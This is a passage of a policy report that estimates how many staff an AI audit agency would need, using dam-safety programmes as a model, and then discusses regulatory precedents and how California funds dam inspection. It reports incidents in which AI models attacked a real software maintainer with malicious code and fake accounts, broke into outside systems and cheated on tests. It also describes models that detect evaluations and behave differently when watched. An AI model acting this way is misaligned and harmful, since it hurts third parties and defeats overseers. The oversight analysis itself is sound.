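Michigan's dam safety calculation also works for AI audits. The estimates below assume the agency covers five developers and its own staff do all the work. Each cell gives the number of times staff do the task in a year, multiplied by the person-days it takes each time.

| Task | Low | Middle | High | Basis of the middle figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate models before release | 10 × 40 = 400 | 20 × 140 = 2,800 | 30 × 400 = 12,000 | Number adapted from 2026 releases; time assumed |
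| Review safeguards and security | 5 × 60 = 300 | 5 × 140 = 700 | 5 × 280 = 1,400 | Assumed |
| Check models used only inside the company | 5 × 60 = 300 | 10 × 140 = 1,400 | 20 × 140 = 2,800 | Time and frequency from METR's work |
| Follow up incidents | 3 × 90 = 270 | 6 × 180 = 1,080 | 12 × 360 = 4,320 | Team size and duration published; the rest assumed |
| Enforce the rules | 5 × 15 = 75 | 5 × 60 = 300 | 5 × 200 = 1,000 | Assumed |
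| Build and maintain tests | 468 | 2,340 | 7,020 | Assumed: 2, 10 or 30 people all year |
| **Total person-days** | **1,813** | **8,620** | **28,540** | |

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released notable models at a rate of about six a year. Five companies releasing models at that rate would produce 30 a year. The middle estimate assumes that a third of these differ too little from earlier models to need a full evaluation. The high figure of 400 person-days per evaluation is about a quarter of AISI's upper limit, and the low figure of 40 is equivalent to four people working for two weeks.

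The 140 person-days in the middle column come from METR's work at Anthropic. The figure best fits the checks on internal models, since METR was studying what happened inside the company. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single month. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, which suggests about two checks a year for each company.

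The incident figures come from a case at AISI. During the institute's hacking tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI published its investigation about twelve weeks later, and six people wrote the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Six people working half-time for twelve weeks would put in 180 person-days. The low and high figures assume quarter-time and full-time work.

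Michigan's calculation includes nothing like the last task, building tests. Dam engineers can use the same stability calculation for decades, but AI auditors need harder tests as models improve. METR (2025) reported that frontier models could already complete many of the tasks used for its best-known measurement, most of which take human contractors eight hours or less, so its staff were building longer tasks.

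Converting these totals into staff numbers means adding 5% for training, dividing by 234 working days, and then adding the 30% that ASDSO allowed in Michigan for a supervisor and clerical support. This gives about 11, 50 and 170 people.

Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others at their middle values, shows which ones matter most:

| Input | Staff needed at the low value | Staff needed at the high value |
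|---|---|---|
| Person-days per evaluation before release (40 or 400) | 39 | 81 |
| People building tests (2 or 30) | 39 | 78 |
| Evaluations before release per year (10 or 30) | 42 | 58 |
| Checks on internal models per year (5 or 20) | 46 | 58 |
| Person-days per incident (90 or 360) | 47 | 57 |
| Person-days per enforcement case (15 or 200) | 49 | 54 |

The two inputs that affect the total most are among those with the least published evidence. AISI and METR could narrow the range considerably by publishing how many person-days they spend on each evaluation and on building tests.

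A second estimate gives a similar total. Anthropic has given six METR employees workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six auditors at each of five companies, plus ten people building tests and another 30% for management and clerical support, would make 52 people. The match is partly luck, since METR's six may not all work at Anthropic full-time.

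### Why a six-month lag can be a large shortage

The EU's AI Office has about 35 people working on enforcement, by the lower count. If it needed 50, its staffing gap would be about 1.4, almost the same as the Texas dam programme's in 2021. (The Office covers more companies than the estimate does, so its real need may be greater.) What happens after that depends on three growth rates: the workload's (g), the staff's (h), and that of the work each auditor completes in a year (p). The gap narrows only if h + p is greater than g:

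**Staffing gap after t years = starting gap × e^((g − h − p) × t)**

These are logarithmic rates, as in the time lag formula, because ordinary annual percentage rates can't be added together accurately. A workload that doubles yearly has a g of 0.69. If staff and output per auditor grew at the same rate, each would have to grow by about 41% a year to match it.

Suppose that an AI agency starts with the Texas programme's gap of 1.42, that its workload doubles every year, and that it hires nobody and works no faster:

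| | Dams in Texas | AI audits |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of the workload | 2.4% | 100% |
| Staffing gap at the start | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Time lag at the start | 15 years | 6 months |
| Staffing gap after three years | 1.5 | 11.4 |
| Time lag after three years | 18 years | 3.5 years |

In both cases the time lag grows by one year every year, because the number of staff stays the same. But a one-year lag leaves a dam programme with 98% of the staff it needs and an AI agency with half. Even an AI agency that is only six months behind lacks the staff for about 30% of its work.

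To stay only six months behind, an agency would have to double its output every year. If it did this only by hiring, its staff would grow from 35 to 280 in three years, and the staffing gap would still be 1.42.

### How fast is the work growing?

Nobody has measured the growth of the AI audit workload, so a yearly doubling is only a scenario. The available figures track other things.

Releases are the easiest to count, but a release may need a full evaluation or hardly any new work. Auditors could presumably use many of the same tests on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for example. Counting only public releases would also miss some of the riskiest work, which happens before a release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were now emerging during development itself, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

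Computing power predicts the cost of running tests better than it predicts how many staff an agency needs. A model trained with ten times as much computing power doesn't necessarily take ten times as many staff to test. Computing power doesn't closely track capability either. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny.

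METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Across all developers the figure is 1.4. These figures compare rates of improvement, so they don't mean that the audit workload doubles every year. A higher score may not require new tests until a model can do something that auditors haven't had to examine before.

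A growth rate can be misleading without the starting amount. According to the UK government, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. That increase added less than one person-day to an audit, but another 40-fold rise would take the time from seven hours to seven working weeks.

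The companies' own safety arguments are perhaps the most direct measure available of the audit workload. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report rested on three general claims about its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, several with further claims under them, and also covers models the company hadn't released. The reviewing work has surely grown, though it may not have grown in proportion, because some of those claims are quick to check.

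Government hiring has been much slower than a yearly doubling. Michigan's dam safety staff grew by about 28% a year in the five years after the Edenville failure, and the Texas programme's by about 7% a year between 2020 and 2025. If an AI agency grew as fast as Michigan's and its workload doubled yearly, each auditor would have to complete about 56% more work than the year before to keep the gap from widening.

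### What automated auditing can add

AI can already do some auditing work on a scale that people can't. After finding that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models at work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). At one minute per transcript, a human team would have needed about 82 person-years for that review.

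An earlier automated search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which recorded a fourth break-in. Anthropic found the set in August while collecting material for METR. The automation was very productive, but the company found the gap partly because outsiders had asked to see the files.

Auditors also have to check their automated tools. AISI built a monitor to detect models that cheat on its tests, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and measured how often it missed cheating that staff had found by hand. It still treats the monitor's results as a minimum estimate of cheating. An agency that used a developer's own model to audit that developer would need further checks, because the model might share the faults it was meant to find.

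Some tasks will speed up much more than others. In the middle estimate, evaluating models and building tests take up about 60% of the person-days. If AI cut the time for both by 90% and nothing else changed, each auditor would do 2.2 times as much work. A workload that doubled yearly would cancel out that gain in about 13 months. After that, an agency would also need to speed up interviews, security reviews and enforcement, which depend more on other people's answers and on decisions that somebody must defend.

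An agency can also raise its productivity somewhat by using software that others have built. In June 2026 AISI, which had already released Inspect, announced that it was making more of its evaluation software public.

AISI's output dropped that summer, though. After the incident with Mythos 5, the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several teams worked on this, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, before most testing resumed around the start of October. Staffing estimates rarely include the time auditors need to stop and repair their own systems.

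### Models that recognise tests

Auditors want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use, but they mostly see how it behaves in tests, and models are getting better at telling the two apart. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this makes tests that look only at a model's answers less useful, especially tests for deception, because the model may behave more safely when it detects a test.

Recent models more often consider that they might be in a test. In one UK government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than the researchers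 had expected.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less if it doesn't change the model's behaviour, so Anthropic tries to measure whether it does. A judging model classified 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2 as showing that test awareness had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An auditor would need that estimate to correct the results.

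Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, though bad behaviour is still worth taking seriously. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulations, Mythos 5 often produced poor reasons for treating the people it was attacking as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

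Auditors therefore need to make tests more realistic, run more versions of each, and examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. No evaluator has published how much time this adds. The middle estimate would rise from 50 people to 58 if it made each pre-release evaluation take 50% longer, and to 67 if it doubled the time. Some doubt would still remain, because a model may recognise even a more realistic test as a test.

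### What it would take to catch up

The results below all start from a staffing gap of 1.42. Staff growth of 28% a year is Michigan's rate after the dam failures, and the other rates are assumptions:

| Workload per year | Staff per year | Output per auditor per year | Staffing gap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100% | +28% | −20% | 10.6 |
| +100% | +28% | No change | 5.4 |
| +100% | +28% | +50% | 1.6 |
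| +100% | +50% | +50% | 1.0 |
| +50% | +28% | No change | 2.3 |
| +50% | +28% | +50% | 0.7 |

If the workload doubles every year, an agency would have to increase both its staff and its output per auditor by 50% a year to close the gap in three years. An agency with 35 people would need about 118 by the end of that period. It would also need new gains from automation every year, since a single improvement, however large, raises output only once.

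An agency that can't grow this fast could evaluate fewer models, but it would still have to build tests, check internal models and investigate incidents. In the middle estimate, halving the number of full evaluations before release would therefore cut the staff needed only from 50 to 42.

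## Which features of the dam record carry over to AI

Michigan's staffing calculation is easy to apply to AI audits because it works for any job that can be divided into tasks. The history of the dam programmes is harder to apply, because a forecast based on it assumes that whatever kept the states short of engineers will also affect an AI audit body, and AI developers differ from dam owners in several important ways.

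The table compares eight features. "Smaller" means the feature should make the staffing gap smaller for AI than for dams, other things being equal.

| Feature | Dams | Frontier AI | Likely effect on the AI gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of regulated bodies | About 1,734 dams per state | Five to ten American firms | Smaller |
| Ability to pay | Many owners can't afford repairs | Firms could afford repairs and fees | Smaller, if a government collects the money |
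| Speed of change | Little change in a year | Changes within weeks | Much larger |
| Knowledge of how failures happen | Mostly well established | Contested | Larger |
| Reach of the harm | Usually one river valley | Possibly worldwide | Probably larger |
| Political influence | Local owners and lakeside residents | Firms that governments rely on | Similar or larger |
| Disasters that prompt funding | Frequent, mostly minor | Early incidents with little visible harm | Similar so far |
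| Level of government | Mostly states | Divided, with no federal audit law | Smaller with one national auditor, larger with many |

### Few firms with plenty of money

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) counts five to ten frontier developers in the United States. An auditor who spent a few years on one of them could learn how the company works in practice, but no engineer in Michigan could get to know 1,069 dams that well.

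The developers are also far richer than dam owners. ASDSO estimated in 2025 that repairing the country's nonfederal dams would cost $165.2 billion, and many of the owners can't pay. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, about three times the repair bill for the dams. A developer can therefore afford to fix almost any fault that requires only money. Faults that take time to fix are harder to deal with, because a company that holds back a model may lose its lead to one that doesn't.

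AI developers' wealth makes them harder to audit in one respect. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, warns that officials may become too deferential, especially if the firms "can offer substantially higher salaries than the public sector". The developers' money also doesn't pay for auditors unless a government collects some of it. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examines models from some of the richest companies in the country, but its budget is less than half the size of California's dam safety budget.

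### Fast change and poorly understood failures

Speed probably matters more than the other features because its effect compounds. An AI audit body that started with twice the staff it needed would lose that surplus in about 19 months if its workload doubled every year and its staff grew by 28% a year, as Michigan's did after the Edenville failure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the firms change much more slowly than their models. They conclude that a law aimed at large developers would need updating less often than one aimed at models with particular technical features. That would help legislators, but auditors would still have to examine each important new model.

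AI auditors also know less than dam inspectors about what to look for. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the nature of dangerous model properties "murky and contested". In the OpenAI incident of summer 2026, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. They were the company's own engineers and had full access. Engineers misread warning signs at dams too, but an ordinary calculation would have exposed the weak slope at Edenville. Auditors have no agreed method for predicting whether an AI agent will break out of a test.

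Repairs after dam failures in 23 states cost $54.3 million in one recent year, according to ASDSO. The possible harm from AI is much wider. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* reports that leading scientists and executives fear "catastrophic risks on a global scale". A wider danger justifies more thorough audits, which take more staff. It also gives each government a reason to leave the expense to others, since an audit in London protects people in Ohio. But governments that shared their findings could avoid repeating one another's work.

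### Influence, disasters and the level of government

Dam owners have some political influence. Texas exempted more than 3,000 dams from regulation, and worries about repair costs helped delay Michigan's reforms. AI developers have more influence, partly because governments use their products and, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, sometimes depend on them for investment and taxes. In 2026 the Commerce Department, intelligence agencies and pro-industry factions fought over federal AI policy. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that President Trump dropped an executive order at the last minute and that announcements about the federal AI centre's testing disappeared from a government website.

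AI developers don't always use their influence against oversight. OpenAI proposed compulsory federal evaluations, and the heads of several laboratories said in September that progress was too fast. Their influence is therefore less predictable than that of a dam owner facing a repair bill.

Warnings about AI have come early. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, called the OpenAI incident an early warning of one way humans could lose control of AI. Britain announced its extra £120 million for AISI within months of the incident, though that may not have been the reason. The United States responded more slowly to an earlier scare over Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the think tank IFP, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to the model weeks after its release.

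These incidents did much less visible harm than a flood, and dam programmes got most of their money after floods. Waiting for a worse incident before funding AI audits could do great harm. Michigan took five years and ten months to fund the staff that reviewers recommended after the Edenville dam failed. An AI workload that doubled every year would grow about 57-fold in that time.

The last feature, the level of government, matters because dividing responsibility for AI among governments can multiply the work. An AI model is available everywhere, so several governments may audit the same developer, whereas each dam stands in one place and the 50 states can split inspections without repeating them. If three governments each fully audited the same five developers, they would need 150 people in total, at the middle estimate of 50 staff each.

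A single national auditor would avoid this within the United States, but Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called consensus on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year". Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that states should act unless Congress does. State action may be the only realistic way to get an audit law soon, though it would be wasteful for each state to build its own testing team. A federal auditor would have problems too. The Federation of American Scientists warns that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have put new limits on the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

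### Marchant's pacing problem

Long before frontier AI, legal scholars worried that governments were falling behind technology. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant of Arizona State University describes the "pacing problem", which arises when a technology affects society "too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations". Larry Downes, quoted in *three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018), says that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally."

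In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a collection he edited with two colleagues, Marchant also argues that legislators often write laws as if conditions won't change, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. One of his examples is the US Clean Air Act. In 1990 Congress tied a scale of requirements to the existing ozone limit, even though the Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the scale no longer made sense.

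The dam record supports the part of Marchant's argument about slow institutions. Dam technology hardly changes, yet Michigan's legislature took more than five years after a disaster to pass stricter standards. If governments can't keep up with earth embankments, they will probably do much worse with models that change every few weeks. This is the best reason to think that the dam record understates the AI problem.

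AI regulators also face a difficulty that dam regulators mostly avoided. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes it as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a government can most easily redirect a technology early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but change is difficult once the harm is clear. With dams, the main danger was obvious from the start, because a broken dam floods the people below it.

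Marchant would rely more on soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and codes that courts don't directly enforce. He notes that the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology 15 years after he heard people insist on one. But he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez studied 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were met. Soft law doesn't remove the need for auditors, because somebody would still have to check those commitments.

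Critics object to the idea of a race between law and technology. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, says it treats both as things "at a measurable stage of sophistication or progress". She replaces it with four separate problems:

- A new activity may need a law of its own.
- It may be unclear how an existing law applies.
- A rule may cover too much or too little.
- The original reason for a rule may have disappeared.

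In an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she writes that most new technology doesn't require the law to change, because ordinary law already covers what people do with it.

AI oversight has examples of at least three of these problems. AISI would need a new law to demand access to models. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the summer's break-ins. And Illinois's audit law applies only to developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised the same threshold in an earlier California bill because it would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding. (The weakness matters less in Illinois for a company that also has a larger model above the threshold.)

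Hiring more inspectors would solve none of the four problems on Bennett Moses's list. The states' main problem with dams was a different one, having too few people to apply existing rules. An AI audit body could easily have all five problems.

Other critics deny that technology sets the pace by itself. Jones (2017) complains in *Does Technology Drive Law?* that the belief that law can't keep up "has gone unchecked for decades". Kaminski and Jones emphasise in *Constructing AI Speech* that law also shapes technology. According to a Jotwell review of his book, Ryan Calo blames recurring misconceptions that "make technology appear inevitable".

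If they are right, a government has some control over how fast its audit workload grows. Dam owners have to wait for their permits when a state is short of engineers, whereas AI models are released unexamined when there are too few auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers commit in advance to which reviews must be complete before their next major step. If that rule were binding, companies would have a strong reason to want the auditor well staffed. They would also have a reason to seek, as OpenAI did in its June proposal, a deadline after which they could release a model even if its review was unfinished.

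### Are banks and nuclear plants better comparisons?

The best argument against using dams as the precedent is in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, though it doesn't discuss dams. They want to regulate AI developers as whole companies, as American law often does with banks and insurers. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, they argue, whereas a failure inside a bank "can turn a safe financial product into a high-risk one overnight". Much of the danger from an AI developer likewise depends on what the company does day to day, such as how it guards its secrets and monitors its staff.

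Wills recommends the methods of bank supervisors, who can read internal documents, interview employees at any level and require changes when they see something worrying. He notes that governments also supervise aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where companies know more than officials do. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy "the most direct parallel" to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because of the scale of a possible catastrophe and the need to settle liability beforehand.

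On this view, the dam record is a misleading precedent because dams have thousands of small owners. An AI regulator would have only a few large firms to watch and could charge them for the work instead of asking a legislature for money every year.

But neither comparison fits completely. Nuclear operators resemble AI developers in their wealth and the damage they could do, but their reactors change about as slowly as dams. Banks change faster, but their supervisors have advantages that most AI evaluators lack. Rosenbacke and colleagues list three: a bank can't stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and as a last step it can act, for example by freezing a product. They argue that the outside evaluators Anthropic planned to admit would have none of these, even with an employee's access.

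Regulators may not use even the strong powers they have. Switzerland's financial supervisor raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. California's dam regulator has been similarly reluctant to fine owners.

The number of firms could grow, too. Caputo (2025) explains that governments could concentrate on large companies because training a leading model took resources that regulators could track, and warns that this way of building models may be ending. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts the few large facilities that train models with the many small transactions through which people use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that once a developer has published a model's weights, a supervisor has no company to work inside. If dangerous models became that widespread, auditors would have to choose which ones to leave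 unexamined, much as dam inspectors do with dams.

Bank supervision is probably a better guide to how an auditor should deal with a developer, but dam inspection is more useful for understanding how a small agency fares when it depends on a legislature for money, as the Commerce Department's AI testing centre does now.

### One case, chosen because it went badly

The dam record shows that a shortage of inspectors can last for decades, but it can't show how often that happens. Anyone who looks for an understaffed inspection programme will find one, and dams are a convenient example because officials and engineers have published decades of figures on the shortage. A programme that has had enough inspectors for 50 years gives people little reason to set up a task force or write a report.

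The same problem exists within dam safety. Michigan's figures are detailed because the Edenville Dam failed, and Texas published its figures while asking for more staff after a critical audit. States without a disaster or a dispute may have smaller staffing gaps that nobody has calculated.

People who prefer other precedents also use them selectively. The Federation of American Scientists lists aircraft among products whose makers must submit to independent testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues use aircraft as a warning, because the regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX and two crashes of that model killed 346 people. Both are right about aviation, but each describes only the part that supports its argument.

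Rosenbacke and colleagues also examined fifty older safeguards and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. Fifty cases are better evidence than one, but many of these, such as the football referee and the automatic halt in stock trading, are familiar because they lasted. A rule that somebody tried and abandoned is less likely to appear on such a list.

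A fair sample would need a rule for choosing cases that doesn't depend on how they turned out. Researchers could pick several countries and include every programme in which a public body checks technical work that could kill people or cause enormous losses. That would cover nuclear power, aviation, medicines, banking, mines, pipelines and lifts as well as dams, and it should include programmes that governments later abolished. The researchers would compare the number of staff each programme needed with the number it had on fixed dates, say every five years, because figures collected after a disaster tend to show a programme at its worst.

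The features of each programme would also need to be recorded. Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the right precedent depends on what AI turns out to be like. Nuclear governance may fit if AI is dangerous, expensive to acquire and use, and reliant on physical equipment that governments can monitor, while genetic engineering may be closer if AI is dangerous but easy to obtain.

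A sample of 30 programmes would give a rough idea of how common serious shortages are. If 10 of them had less than half the staff they needed, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 19% to 51%. Finding the causes would be much harder, because eight features with only two possible values each can combine in 256 ways, too many for 30 programmes to show which feature made the difference.

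Closer comparisons would give better evidence about causes. Researchers could study one regulator before and after it started charging fees, or compare the states' dam programmes, which regulate similar structures under different laws and budgets. But they might not find an older programme whose workload doubled every year.

### Causes and direction, but not size

Some of the main causes of the dam inspector shortage have little to do with dams. For example, funding comes mostly after visible harm, and offices are too busy to prove that they are overloaded. An AI audit body that depended on yearly funding from a legislature would face the same pressures, so its shortage of auditors would probably persist or grow between scares.

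If that prediction is right, governments will add to AI auditors' duties faster than they add staff, and the largest increases in staff will follow incidents rather than reports about workload. Steady hiring in line with the number of models that need evaluation would be evidence against it.

The dam record is much less useful for predicting the size of the gap. Texas had almost enough posts in 2025, while Michigan in 2020 needed nearly five times its staff. Because the gap varies so much among programmes doing similar work, nobody can apply a figure from dams to AI. Anyone preparing a budget for an AI audit body should work out its tasks and person-days directly. The dam record is a reason to ask for enough staff at the start, because a promise to add them later may not be kept until after a disaster.

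## How dam inspection has been paid for

States pay their dam inspectors with taxes, federal grants and fees from dam owners, and many combine these. California, the clearest case of a state switching sources, stopped spending general taxes on dam safety in 2004 and made owners pay the whole cost. By 2019–20 the programme's budget had grown by about 70% after inflation, although the number of dams had hardly changed. Much of that growth probably came after the Oroville emergency of 2017, so the fees explain only part of it.

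### Taxes

An appropriation is money that a legislature grants an agency for a budget period, usually one or two years. The agency requests an amount, the governor includes some or all of it in a budget proposal, and legislators decide the final amount. A dam programme competes with schools, prisons and health care for this money, and legislators can take some back partway through the year if tax revenue falls short.

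Colorado did this in 2002–03. Its Division of Water Resources, which handles water rights as well as dam safety, had about $19.3 million from the state's general fund, the main pot of tax money. The state cut that by 4%, then 6%, then 5%, according to a briefing by the Colorado Division of Water Resources. Staff costs took up 92.5% of the money. Even if the division had stopped spending on everything else, it would have found only half of the 15%, so the rest had to come from staff. Its department couldn't easily protect it either, because the division accounted for 67% of the department's general-fund money. (Dam safety may have lost more or less than the division as a whole.)

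Money for repairs is just as vulnerable to cuts. In 2023, California started a grant programme for dam repairs with an initial $100 million. The next year, facing a large deficit, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed taking back half. Legislators at first kept the full amount in their budget, LAist reported, but they gave up the $50 million in the final deal, according to CalMatters (2024). The programme was still getting started, which presumably made it easier to cut.

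Paying for inspections with taxes has one clear advantage, since no dam owner gets a bill it can't pay. But it didn't prevent the shortage of staff and money that ASDSO (2006) told Congress had left most states "overwhelmed".

### Federal grants

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gives states two kinds of grant through its National Dam Safety Program. The grants totaled $18.8 million for fiscal year 2026, according to International Water Power's *FEMA awards $18.8m for US dam safety* (2026). Of this, $11.4 million was for repairing or removing high-hazard dams. States pass that $11.4 million on to other public bodies and nonprofits, as FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 National Dam Safety Program* (2026) explains, so it doesn't pay for inspectors.

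The other $7.4 million was for the states' own programmes, which can spend it on training staff, inspecting more dams, issuing permits faster and testing emergency plans, according to FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2025 National Dam Safety Program State Assistance Grant* (2025). An even split among 50 states would give each $148,000, about the estimated cost of one post in Michigan. But an undated listing by eCivis, a grants database, shows about the same total divided into some 50 awards of $40,000 to $550,000.

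The 2021 infrastructure law funded both schemes, for repairs and for state programmes, over five years, according to FEMA. In fiscal 2022 they offered $22 million for repairs and about $11 million for state programmes, according to WaterISAC's *FEMA Accepting Applications for $33 Million in Dams Safety Funding Opportunities*. In April 2024 FEMA (2024) announced $26 million in awards to state programmes, and the 2026 amount is 72% lower than that.

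The money also came late. In 2022 states had 60 days to apply, ending in mid-July. In 2026 they had 15 days, from August 18 to September 2 (FEMA, 2026), four weeks before the federal fiscal year ended. A programme manager planning the year's staffing couldn't have known how much to expect.

Congress also caps funding for the national programme. FEMA's *National Dam Safety Biennial Report 2014 2015* (2020) gives a maximum authorisation of $13.4 million a year at that time, but Congress still has to vote the money and can vote less.

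Oregon shows why a state would hesitate to hire permanent staff with these grants. It used to receive about $180,000 every two years, and the infrastructure law raised that to as much as $365,000 a year, about four times the earlier rate. If Oregon had hired two more engineers with the increase, it would have needed another way to pay them within a few years. Grants are better suited to temporary work, such as a stability study, a training course or organizing old drilling records.

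### California sends owners the bill

California already charged dam owners small fees before 2004. An owner paid $200 a year for each dam, plus $24 per foot of its height. Anyone building or altering a dam also paid a filing fee based on the cost of the project. The fees brought in about $2.4 million a year in total, while the governor's budget for 2003–04 proposed spending $8.8 million on dam safety. The money went into the general fund, so it didn't add to the programme's budget.

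The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislators on the budget, recommended that dam owners pay the full cost of inspections. It argued that inspections gave owners fewer safety problems and cheaper insurance, and that the state was in effect giving them a permit to operate. It noted that owners of lifts and amusement park rides already paid nearly all the cost of their inspections. Over half of the dams belonged to water districts and other local agencies, most of which could pass the cost on to customers.

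The Association of California Water Agencies complained that one version of the plan, which would have charged 20 cents for each acre-foot of storage, would penalise districts for storing water, according to WaterWorld's *Proposed fees could penalize districts for water storage* (2003). The agencies had a point about who benefits, because people downstream gain at least as much from an inspection as the owner does, and an owner who has just learned that a spillway needs millions of dollars of work may not feel like a beneficiary. The danger created by the owner's dam is a better argument for the fee than any benefit the owner gets from the inspection.

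The legislature chose a fee based on height. From 2004, owners paid $400 per dam plus $110 per foot, according to the California Code, so the yearly bill for a 50-foot dam rose from $1,400 to $5,900. The change was mainly a way to save tax money. The Legislative Analyst's Office had proposed replacing $7.8 million from the general fund with fees, which would have saved taxpayers $5.4 million without adding any staff.

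The 2004 law allowed the department to raise the fees to cover increases in the cost of living, according to the California Water Commission's *Consideration of Annual Fee Regulations* (2019). But the law didn't provide for new duties, a weakness that mattered later.

### The formula after Oroville

In June 2017, four months after the Oroville spillway broke up, the California legislature changed the law again. It removed the fee schedule from the statute and told the Department of Water Resources to write one that covered its reasonable costs. Those costs now included more detailed re-evaluations of spillways and similar structures, reviews of maps showing which areas would flood if a dam failed, and a financial reserve.

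This made the charge a full cost-recovery fee, which regulators set so that it covers the cost of regulation. *Section 315* of the California Code of Regulations gives the method. The department starts with the cost of the programme in the state budget, subtracts what it earns from filing fees, and corrects for any surplus or shortfall from the year before. For 2019–20 the calculation was:

| Step | Amount |
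|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $20.9 million |
| Subtract filing fees | −$2.5 million |
| Add the correction from the previous year | +$0.5 million |
| **Annual fees to collect** | **$18.9 million** |
| Flat charge: 5%, divided among 1,246 dams | $945,000, or about $758 per dam |
| Charge by height: 95% | $17.96 million |

The department divides the last amount by the combined height of the dams to get the rate per foot. The average bill was about $15,200, but owners of tall dams paid far more and many small owners paid far less.

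From July 2020 the department reduced the share it collected by height from 95% to 80% and collected the other 15% through a surcharge. Except for low-hazard dams, which are exempt, the surcharge applies to dams with large spillways or saddle dams (separate dams that close low points around a reservoir) that hold back water. These structures take extra work to regulate, and Oroville had shown the danger of overlooking one. The surcharge is a rate multiplied by the dam's height charge and by the number of such structures, counting at most two. If the rate were 0.3, for example, a dam with a $20,000 height charge and two large spillways would pay another $12,000.

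The change raised fees for about 214 dams and cut them for more than 1,000, according to Maven's Notebook's *CA Water Commission* (2019), an account of the meeting that approved it. Moving costs onto the dams that cause the most work seems fair, and it also gave most owners a reason to support the change.

The yearly correction is the formula's most useful feature. Section 6307 of the California Water Code requires the department to adjust the fees if it collected more or less than the programme cost, so a shortfall raises the next year's bills without a new vote on the fee. The correction also makes bills harder for owners to predict. They asked for a year's notice of increases, but Sharon Tapia, who ran the Division of Safety of Dams, said the division didn't always know the amounts that far ahead. Owners normally learn by April 30 what they must pay on July 1.

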